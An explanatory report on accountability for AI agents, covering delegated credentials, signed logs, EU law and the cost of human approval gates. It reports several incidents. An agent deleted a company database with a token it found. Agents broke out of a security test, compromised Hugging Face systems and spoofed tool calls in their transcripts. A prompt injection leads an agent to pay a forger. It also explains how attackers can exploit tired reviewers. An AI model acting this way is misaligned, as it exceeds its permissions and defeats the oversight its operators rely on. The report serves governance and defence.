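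An identity also needs protection against copying. An ordinary access token works for anyone who has it, so the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could use one it had found. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each agent to have a short-lived credential tied to a private key that the agent's own software generates and keeps. Someone who copies the credential can't use it without the key.

### Acting on someone's behalf

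The bank needs to know which agent is making a payment and for whom. If the invoice agent logs in as the clerk, the bank's records show that the clerk paid. With an "on behalf of" credential, the agent identifies itself as an agent and shows that the clerk delegated the task to it. The credential also states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

Delegation can pass through several agents:

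| Holder | Acts for | May do | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | The clerk | Pay known suppliers up to €500 per payment | 18:00 |
| Sub-agent for foreign suppliers | The clerk, through the invoice agent | Pay known foreign suppliers up to €200 per payment | 12:00 |

Each party signs the permission it passes on, and the sub-agent presents the whole chain to the bank. If *A₁* to *Aₙ* are the sets of actions that each grant in the chain allows, the last agent may do only what all of them allow:

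*A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ*

The sub-agent can therefore pay up to €200 until noon. If the invoice agent had mistakenly granted it €5,000, the sub-agent's limit would be €500, because the invoice agent can't pass on more than it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the Biscuit token, a credential that enforces this rule. Each holder can add restrictions but can't remove earlier ones, and the recipient can verify the token without contacting its issuer.

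Narrowing each grant doesn't limit total spending. If the invoice agent may spend €2,000 a day and starts five sub-agents with the same daily limit, every grant is valid, but the sub-agents can together spend €10,000 a day. The payment software has to count all their payments against the clerk's original limit.

Permissions also change during a task, so an auditor needs to know the order of events. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose separate records for conversations with the user, the agent's actions, each delegation and each change in permissions, all with a shared identifier. Their sample records are only placeholders, but they happen to show what an auditor could find. The agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, and the user approves write access to the calendar at 10:02. Between the two, the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send emails, although none of the agent's own recorded permissions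 includes this. In a real case, the auditor would ask why the event came before the approval and where the agent got the permission to send emails.

### Which of these are standards?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. An individual Internet-Draft is only a proposal, though its author may intend it to become a standard, as Sharif does.

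| Work | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | A format for linked log records | Individual draft, August 2026 |
| Agent auditing architecture (Kuehlewind and Birkholz) | Who records what, and how others verify it | Individual draft, May 2026 |
| Agent authentication and authorisation (Kasselman and colleagues) | Agent identity and delegation | Adopted by an IETF working group, September 2026; still a draft |
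| HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) | Signed web requests | Published on the IETF's standards track, 2024 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Signed permission for purchases | Industry protocol announced by Google, 2025 |

When an IETF working group adopts a draft, its participants take over the text and develop it further. As Zhao points out, the adopted draft's minimum list of log fields still includes the action an agent requested but not inputs such as the recipient. A log that meets the minimum could show that the invoice agent requested a payment, but not to whom.

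RFC 9421 is the most established of the five. The sender signs chosen parts of a web request and names the key it used, and the recipient verifies the signature with the matching public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way so websites can distinguish them from an impostor's. The internet services company Cloudflare uses parts of the standard to verify requests from agents. Such a signature can show that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not that a particular user wanted it. It also covers only the parts the sender chose, so a bank would have to require that those parts include a hash of the payment details.

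The Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a mandate, a signed statement of what the user allows. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs the final shopping cart, with the items and the price. A user who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may buy only what meets them. An advance mandate is weaker evidence because it leaves the agent a choice. If a clerk signs a mandate for "a suitable printer for up to €300", the shop can prove that she set the limit, but not that she wanted the printer the agent bought.

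### What a valid signature leaves open

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes two kinds of non-repudiation. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that whoever holds a key produced a signature, which existing technology can do reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect. Proving intent remains an open problem because people usually approve a task, which the agent then turns into tool calls.

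Asking the manager to sign every payment only partly solves the problem. If she signs her eighty-first approval of the day without reading it, her signature is still valid. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and signatures would have proved only that they approved it.

A signature from the agent's runtime doesn't show that the agent was following its instructions. If a prompt injection in a forged invoice leads the agent to pay the forger, the runtime signs the payment request with the same key it uses for every other request. The records can still help the company trace the account number to the forged invoice if they include the source of each value.

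Keys can also be stolen, and a thief with the manager's key can produce signatures that nobody can distinguish from hers. Once she reports the theft, the company can revoke the key and reject anything signed later, but payments signed between the theft and her report remain in dispute. A timestamp from an outside party prevents the thief from backdating a new approval to before the report. A device that requires a physical touch for each signature makes remote theft harder. If the company can't show how it protected her key, she can again credibly deny approving a payment.

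When agents from different companies work together, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions and that all of them use a shared tamper-evident log. A signature commits the participant to its account of an action, though it still doesn't prove that the action happened. For example, a supplier that signs a record that it shipped goods on Tuesday can't later change the date to suit its case.

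Kainan and Hershman make the same point about an agent's own records. A valid signature shows that an authorised signer produced the content, not that the content is complete or true. They propose connecting each outcome to the sessions that led to it. When an agent finishes a code change, separate software signs a statement that lists the tools used, the person responsible and the hash of every session log the software collected. A later check blocks the release if the statement is missing or a log no longer matches its hash. The invoice company could block a payment in the same way.

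This makes it easier to find out how a change came about, but a session that never reached the collecting software is also missing from the statement. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but report no results from using it. They work for JFrog, which sells the kind of storage the design needs.

Even imperfect transcripts can help investigators establish what agents did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside investigators examined the agents' transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to share. According to Kainan and Hershman, the investigators also found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A transcript may therefore be unreliable evidence of which calls took place, and investigators should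 compare it with records from the systems that received the calls.

### The privacy cost of good records

The records used to settle disputes also contain a lot of private information. The invoice agent's log would include emails, names and bank details, as well as the time of every decision the manager made. Google has warned that such logs are a target for attackers.

Sharing records between organisations exposes more information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that using the same identifier across services lets them link a user's activities, and that a delegation chain shows outsiders who took part in a task. To limit this, a company can use a different identifier for each service. It can also replace the chain with a meaningless code before a request leaves the company, and keep the key for its auditors. Registering a record with a transparency log reveals that something happened at that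 time, even if the company submits only a hash.

Sharif's format stores hashes instead of the inputs and outputs. A hash can't be reversed, but someone can often guess what produced it. An amount up to €100,000, counted in cents, has only 10 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds to find a match. Adding a long random value to the amount before hashing it prevents this. The auditor then needs the original amount and the random value to check the record, so the company has to store both securely.

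Deleting personal data from a hash chain is awkward, because changing a record breaks the link to the next one. Sharif replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps the original hash so that verification software can accept the break. An administrator could misuse this to hide a payment. The chain also doesn't protect the tombstone's text, such as the reason for the deletion, because it still relies on the original hash. The company should therefore have someone outside the IT department approve and sign each deletion.

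A tombstone can also keep a hash of the deleted content. If a supplier later produces its own copy of a deleted invoice, the auditor can compute the copy's hash and see whether it matches the one in the tombstone. If the original hash was computed with a random value, she can do this only if the company has kept that value. Deleting the value better protects the people named in the invoice, but then nobody can check a copy against the record.

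## Who is responsible for these practices, and what does the law require?

A signed record may prove that someone used the manager's key to approve the €40,000 payment, but it doesn't show who should bear the loss. The manager approved the request on a screen that a software firm designed, for an agent that runs on another company's model and a third company's servers. Responsibility depends on what each of them should have done. Voluntary guidance describes this in some detail. Binding law covers fewer agents, and the European Union's strictest duties start only in December 2027.

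### Dividing the work

Suppose an accounting software firm builds the invoice agent, and the invoice company configures it and runs it on a cloud provider's servers. The firm and the company then share the role of system deployer. The international group that met in Singapore in May 2026 instead gives them separate roles, and it lists tasks under each of its ten principles.

| Practice | Firm that builds the agent | Company that configures and runs it | Cloud provider |
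|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | Ties permissions to the current task and checks tool calls before they run | Decides which actions need fresh authorisation | Supplies an isolated environment |
| Identity | Builds the system that issues credentials | Renews and withdraws credentials | Makes credentials useless outside their intended environment |
| Records | Logs inputs, tool calls, results and reasons | Protects the logs and sets up alerts | No separate task |
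| Human oversight | Builds the review screens and the means to pause | Chooses which actions a person reviews | No separate task |
| Stopping | Builds a stop control outside the model's reasoning | Decides when to intervene | Reverses the agent's effects if it controls the environment |

The model developer has fewer tasks. It tests the model against attacks before release, gives others verifiable information about it, and announces important changes so they can recheck their agents.

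Some tasks belong to whoever controls the relevant part of the system. When several agents work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them has to keep logs and human oversight consistent. Reversing a harmful action could fall to the invoice company, the cloud provider or both, so their contract should name one of them. Otherwise each may wait for the other while the forged account number stays in the supplier's record.

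None of these lists includes the clerk who gives the agent its task. Singapore's own framework does address users, mainly by recommending that companies inform and train them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, lists "enabling end-user responsibility" as one of the framework's four areas. A clerk can be expected to check an account number if someone has shown her how, but not to notice that the agent's login has too many permissions.

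### When every party can blame another

In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that buys a plane ticket instead of cheesecake ingredients. The model developer, the system deployer, the user and the airline can each blame the others. Shavit and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a party may be held responsible for harm it could not reasonably have prevented.

Their remedy is to agree in advance on what careful developers, deployers and users do. After an accident, one can look for the party that departed from the agreed practice. Suppose the practice is that purchases above €100 wait for the user's approval. If the deployer left out the approval gate, it is at fault. If the gate showed only "Buy items for your cheesecake?", the deployer is still largely at fault, because the user couldn't have known she was buying a flight. If the screen showed the flight,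 the date and the price, the user has a much weaker complaint.

Efficiency in reducing harm is a reason to place a duty on the party that can prevent the harm with the least burden. An airline, for example, could demand proof that a human wants each ticket, but this would inconvenience all its customers, whereas the agent's deployer can protect all its users by adding one approval step.

The right division of responsibility also depends on where people use the agent. Shavit and colleagues suggest that when a doctor uses an agent for diagnosis in a hospital, more responsibility may fall on the doctor. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a diagnostic app, perhaps more should fall on the company, because its customers can't judge a diagnosis.

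The parties to the PocketOS deletion could blame each other in the same way. Under an agreed baseline, at least the unrestricted token and the missing approval gate would count as departures from good practice, regardless of why the model acted as it did.

### The approver who takes the blame

The invoice company may try to blame the manager because her name is on the approval. Madeleine Clare Elish would call her a "moral crumple zone". She would absorb the blame and protect the companies behind the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they had little practice with.

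An approval gate can create such a person by design. The software firm can say a human approved every large payment, and the company can say it followed the firm's instructions. But if the screen left out the changed account number, or the manager had forty requests to clear before lunch, her approval put her name on the record but provided little protection.

Companies can hardly call this unforeseeable, because MDDI's announcement warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past. A company that relies on approvals should therefore have to show that the approver could have caught the error. Otherwise the fault lies with whoever designed the review or set the approver's workload. This does not apply to a manager who had the right information and enough time but approved the payment without looking.

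### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act uses "deployer" differently from the white paper. Its "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and its "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. The accounting software firm would be the provider of the invoice agent, and the invoice company would be the deployer. The table uses "organisation using the system" instead of "deployer" to avoid confusion.

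| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logs | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 13: transparency | The organisation using the system can interpret its output and receives instructions | Provider |
| 14: human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, monitor it, override it and stop it | Provider |
| 26: use | Competent, trained people with the necessary authority oversee the system; the organisation monitors it, keeps its logs and suspends it if serious risks appear | Organisation using the system |
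| 86: explanation | People affected by certain decisions can get a clear explanation of the system's role | Organisation using the system |

These articles cover three of the four practices unevenly and contain nothing specific about least disruptive defaults. Article 12 requires logs but not signatures, so a company could comply and still be unable to prove who approved the €40,000.

All five articles concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. Article 86 covers only systems from the listed areas, with some exceptions. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the five articles probably would not apply to the invoice agent.

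An agent's provider can change when its use changes. Suppose the invoice company starts using the agent to choose which freelancers to hire, a high-risk use because it falls under employment. This changes the agent's intended purpose, so the company becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the software firm must then give the company documents, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless the firm has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

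General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers advertise them for almost anything. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms isn't enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible. Classification is difficult even for narrower systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

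The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2026, postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same list of areas, so it is likely to have little effect before December 2027.

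Providers will mostly assess their own compliance rather than seek a regulator's approval before sale. National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office can investigate, order a system's withdrawal and impose fines. But the Act gives individuals no right to sue, so a rejected freelancer would have to claim compensation under another law.

### Decisions about people

Europe's data-protection law restricts some automated decisions, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give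 their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. According to guidance from European data-protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant credit.

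If the hiring manager nearly always accepts the agent's ranking of freelancers, the ranking may therefore count as the decision, even though she signs each contract. This is the legal counterpart of the crumple zone problem, because her signature doesn't make the agent's decision hers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would make more automated decisions lawful, but people could still ask for a human to review decisions about them.

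### Who pays for the harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, meaning that a claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the underlying model.

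Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it is defective. Legal 500 adds that a manufacturer is no less liable if a hacker exploited a weakness in the product. So if a prompt injection makes a defective home agent delete a family's photographs, the provider can't reduce its liability by blaming an attacker nobody can find.

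The Directive also makes good records more valuable. When a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written for Irish life science companies, advises businesses to make sure they can find evidence about a product's safety and performance. For an agent, that evidence would include logs of its tool calls and of any change to its model.

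The invoice company could not claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. The Directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. It doesn't cover business data, such as the database that PocketOS lost, or purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong account or an unwanted plane ticket, even if a consumer bought the ticket.

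For such losses, the parties have to rely on their contracts and national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in that law but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). An accounting software firm that limits its liability to a year's subscription fee may therefore owe the company very little of the €40,000.

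Member states also have to turn the Product Liability Directive into national law, and many started late. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by June 2026 ten countries had published drafts and only Hungary had passed its law. Ireland had not published a draft by early December, although its government expected to meet the deadline. Agents already on the market stay under the old rules, but agents change often, and a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. The United Kingdom is only considering a similar reform, and its Law Commission's consultation runs from October 2026 to January 2027.

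California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. In the plane ticket case, the developer, the deployer and the user couldn't defend themselves by blaming the agent, but they could still blame each other.

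### Do the oversight duties fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's oversight rules suit agents poorly. Article 14 relies on people being able to follow what a system is doing while it runs, and to halt it or reverse its output. But an agent may act faster than anyone can read and divide its work among sub-agents. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult if the agent encounters new situations. Returning to a safe state is impossible once the agent has done something irreversible.

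They also find a gap between Articles 14 and 26. The provider must build oversight measures or describe them in its instructions, but they see no clear duty on the organisation using the system to implement those measures. If the software firm supplies an approval gate and the company switches it off, it is uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The software firm also needs detailed information about the model to explain the agent's limitations, but the Act doesn't require the model developer to disclose that much.

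A third criticism is that the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, while an agent's risk depends heavily on its tools and permissions. The invoice agent becomes far more dangerous when it gains permission to make payments, but its purpose stays the same. The Act also largely does not cover the companies that supply the agent's tools, unless they are themselves model or system providers.

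Article 14 of the Act requires oversight that is effective, "appropriate and proportionate", but leaves the method open. A defender of the Act can reasonably argue that people don't need to understand every computation to stop an agent, because ordinary software can refuse its tool calls, limit its speed and hold irreversible actions for review. The Act expressly states when people must confirm individual results. For example, when some systems identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. On this view, if a provider can't build an agent that people can stop safely, the law is meant to keep that agent out of hiring and court proceedings.

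The gap in Article 26 may be narrower than it looks, since an organisation must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the provider tells organisations to keep the approval gate on, switching it off becomes much harder to defend. But this depends on what each provider writes. And Article 14 doesn't, on any reading, apply to an agent that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, however much money the agent can move. The criticism of the Act's scope is therefore stronger than the claim that nobody could comply with its oversight rules.

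### Can an automated reviewer count as human oversight?

Article 14 requires that human beings ("natural persons") can oversee the system, so a second AI model can help the overseer but can't be the overseer. Suppose an automated reviewer checks the tool calls of an agent that recruits staff. If a trained employee sets the reviewer's rules, looks at what it blocks, checks a sample of what it allows and can stop the agent, the provider can reasonably argue that a person oversees the system. If nobody looks at the reviewer's decisions, one model is supervising another and the duty is unmet. Courts haven't ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

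A company that sends every action to a person for approval as a precaution could end up with weaker protection and a weaker legal position. The Act requires effective oversight, and people who answered a stream of prompts in Anthropic's experiment rejected far fewer dangerous commands than software did. Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with a design that encourages them to approve eighty actions a day.

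Article 22 of the data-protection law is stricter. If an agent rejects a freelancer and an automated reviewer confirms the rejection, the decision is still solely automated. The freelancer's right to human intervention requires a person who can reconsider the case and change the result.

### Voluntary guidance

Governments have also published guidance specifically for agents. It came out faster than legislation, and companies can follow it whether or not their agent is high-risk.

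| Guidance | Status | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Launched in January 2026, with a new version in May | Practical steps for organisations that deploy agents |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by six cybersecurity agencies | Published in May 2026 | Security, and starting with low-risk tasks |
| Agent standards work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Initiative launched in 2026; standards in development | Identity, authorisation and security |
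| Implementation opinion of the Cyberspace Administration of China | Policy document of May 2026 | Registration, standards and the growth of the industry |

Governments agree most closely on least privilege. Under Singapore's framework, developers should limit each agent's tools. The cybersecurity agencies warn against broad access, and NIST's work with industry suggests different levels of trust for different settings. China's industry ministry has advised against giving agents administrator privileges. Governments can agree on this easily because it extends an old rule of computer security and doesn't depend on how any particular model behaves.

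They also agree that others must be able to identify an agent, but they would organise this differently. China's opinion calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. NIST's cybersecurity centre is examining how existing methods of identification and authorisation can work for agents. Singapore expects each organisation to track its own agents and establish who is accountable for them. A central register would help a bank find out who made an unfamiliar agent, but the bank would still need a credential to tell that agent from an impostor.

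The cybersecurity agencies are the most reluctant about agents. They suggest that an organisation consider other solutions for repetitive work, while Singapore's ministry presents such work as an opportunity for agents and wants to leave "space for innovation". The two could advise the invoice company differently on whether to install an agent, but they would ask for similar limits if it did.

Singapore's framework is also the most explicit about responsibility. MDDI stresses that humans are ultimately accountable and also asks for "meaningful" control, so it isn't enough for a company to name an approver.

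Guidance can carry legal weight even when it is not law. A court deciding whether a company was careless may consider what careful companies do, and Shavit and colleagues hoped that agreed practices would inform such judgements. If the invoice company let its agent pay new accounts without a check, a supplier's lawyer could show the court several official documents that advise against broad, unsupervised access.

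### What developers disclose

A company can meet its responsibilities only if it knows what the agent's builder has done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much builders tell the public. It covered 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates because they were available to the public, worked with considerable autonomy on general tasks, and either attracted wide interest or came from a large or influential developer. Twelve were chat products with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents.

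Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent as of 31 December 2025, or 1,350 entries in all. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test how the agents behaved. A second person checked every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the results, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| What the developer documents | Agents out of 30 |
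|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Stable identifiers by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in their eight categories on safety, evaluation and social impact. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight, while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one. Four agents that can act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

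Missing documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. A developer may have tested its agent without publishing the results, or may share them only with paying customers. Some products will have changed since December 2025. The counts still fairly measure what a company can find out before talking to a salesperson.

The business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. They also leave many safeguards to the customer. Seven of the thirteen describe optional guardrails but no sandbox. On HubSpot's platform, for example, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as the joint product of the platform provider and the customer, neither of whom can fully see what the other contributed.

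The invoice company would probably buy an agent of this kind. Before signing, it should ask for test results on the agent itself, since results for the underlying model don't cover the agent's tools and permissions. It should also ask which safeguards are on by default and how quickly the vendor will tell it if the model changes. The contract can then state who keeps the logs, who reverses a wrong payment and who bears the loss if the approval screen leaves out a changed account number.

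## How much oversight is worth its cost?

Beyond what the law requires, a company decides for itself which of an agent's actions to review. Every review takes someone's time and delays the action, and a reviewer will sometimes block an action that was fine. A review pays when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds these costs:

*p × L × c > k*

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
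- *c* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches.
- *k* is the cost of one review, including delay and wrongly blocked work.

Suppose each payment by the invoice agent has a 0.2% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and a review costs $2. Without reviews, the company loses $10 per payment on average (0.002 × $5,000).

| | Reviewer catches 89% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented per payment | $8.90 | $1.36 |
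| Cost of the review | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Net benefit | $6.90 | −$0.64 |
| Smallest loss for which a review pays | about $1,120 | about $7,350 |

At these costs, any reviewer who catches more than 20% of wrong payments is worth having, so only the better of the two qualifies. The two rates are those of the automated reviewer and the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study. They are only illustrative, because a clerk checking invoices may do much better or worse.

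If the company loses the full amount of a wrong payment, the last row shows its approval limit. The limit is higher for the weaker reviewer because her time prevents less loss. But a forger who learns the limit will send invoices just below it, which raises *p* for small payments, so the company still needs its daily cap.

The $2 has to cover more than wages. If the reviewer wrongly holds one good payment in 50, and each hold costs $40 in phone calls and late fees, false alarms add about $0.80 to the average cost of a review. Keeping records that prove who approved what also costs money.

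A second reviewer is harder to justify than the first. Once software has caught 89% of the wrong payments, the remaining expected loss is $1.10 per payment. A $2 check by a person would cost more than it saved, even if it caught every remaining error.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule is a special case of an older analysis. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask the user or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants the action and another if not. With *p* now standing for the probability that the user wants it, the expected value of an option is:

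*p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)*

The program chooses the option with the highest result. For an agent that is unsure whether the clerk wants an invoice paid today, the values might be:

| | Clerk wants the payment | Clerk doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With these invented values, the agent should do nothing if *p* is below 12.5%, ask if it is between 12.5% and about 94%, and pay above that. The review rule concerns the upper boundary, between asking and acting.

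The thresholds for acting depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, so it should act even when it is less sure. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds directly, without estimating any values. Horvitz points out that such a threshold still implies a judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the same is true of a company's approval limit.

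Unlike LookOut's user, who knew whether she wanted a meeting, a clerk may not know whether an invoice is forged. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for mistaken answers. After a failure, a robot either carries out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first asks a person, whose answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, it should ask, because asking has an expected cost of 5.4 and acting 7.0. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected cost is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting, so it should act.

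The robot should switch from asking to acting at an accuracy of 82% if a question costs 1 unit, and at about 59% if it costs 3 units. If a question costs 10 units, the robot should never ask. A company that makes its reviewers slow or hard to reach therefore gives a cost-conscious agent a reason to stop consulting them.

### Why more gates can protect less

The catch rate, which we have treated as fixed so far, fell in Anthropic's study from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

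Suppose the invoice agent makes 120 payments a day. Twenty go to new or changed accounts, and each of these payments has a 1% chance of losing $5,000, an average loss of $50. The other 100 are routine, with an average loss of $1 each. The clerk reviews payments in random order and catches 17% of the wrong ones in her first 50 reviews and 5% after that.

| | Review the 20 risky payments | Review all 120 |
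|---|---|---|
| Average catch rate | 17% | 10% |
| Loss prevented per day | $170 | $110 |
| Cost of reviews per day | $40 | $240 |

The hundred extra gates reduce total protection because they take attention away from the risky payments. Reviewing the risky payments first would prevent this, but the extra reviews would still cost $200 a day and prevent less than $9 of losses.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same effect with 125 coding actions. In the model, a reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. Each further review makes them 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions get through if the software refers every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% if it refers only 64% of all actions. With a capacity of 50, the best share to refer is 72%.

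An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the simulated software referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless requests were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it referred 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless requests.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the curve to data from real people. The result shows that the best number of gates can be below the maximum, but a company has to test its own reviewers to find that number.

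Delay matters as well as fatigue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, and separately counts the interruption, the time to answer and the cost of each waiting task. One agent's question can hold up a more urgent one, so ranking each question on its own doesn't always give the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a scheduling method that considers how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

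An agent can also look for the answer itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that old emails contain a missing order number, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. By the model's formula, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% if the first fails, and the third 14% if both fail. At some point, asking becomes the better choice. If the agent has other work to do while it waits, it may be better to ask early. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, so their model covers delay but not fatigue.

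### What lighter oversight does to output

Anthropic reports that among its business customers who adopted auto mode, those who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that await review). It doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Developers who choose auto mode may already have been more productive, or may have more routine work that suits long unattended runs. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether the changes were useful. To measure the effect, a company could assign auto mode to teams at random and compare how much finished work stays in use.

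The figure also comes from work that still had some oversight, since auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check. At Adobe and Nuro, engineers still review the finished pull requests, so they have more to review if agents submit more.

An independent study of that gate, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

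The longer delay probably reflects a growing queue rather than more careful reading, though the study didn't measure reading time. The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, but two findings point towards habituation. Reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

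*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measures how often a gate interrupts. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to install 53 "skills", which are downloadable instructions that teach an agent a task, while software held or blocked commands according to their type. The software intervened 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill. Letting ordinary commands run unattended would have reduced this by 85%, to 25 interventions, or 0.5 per skill. Those 25 concerned the most dangerous actions, such as running code straight from the internet, which the software never exempts.

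### Losses that an average hides

A 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a 0.001% chance of losing $10 million have the same expected loss, $100. But a company can survive losing $10,000 many times, while losing $10 million once may bankrupt it. The company also can't estimate a one-in-100,000 chance from a few thousand payments. A reviewer who catches 89% of harmful actions still misses 11%, so removing the agent's access to actions that could ruin the company is better than reviewing them.

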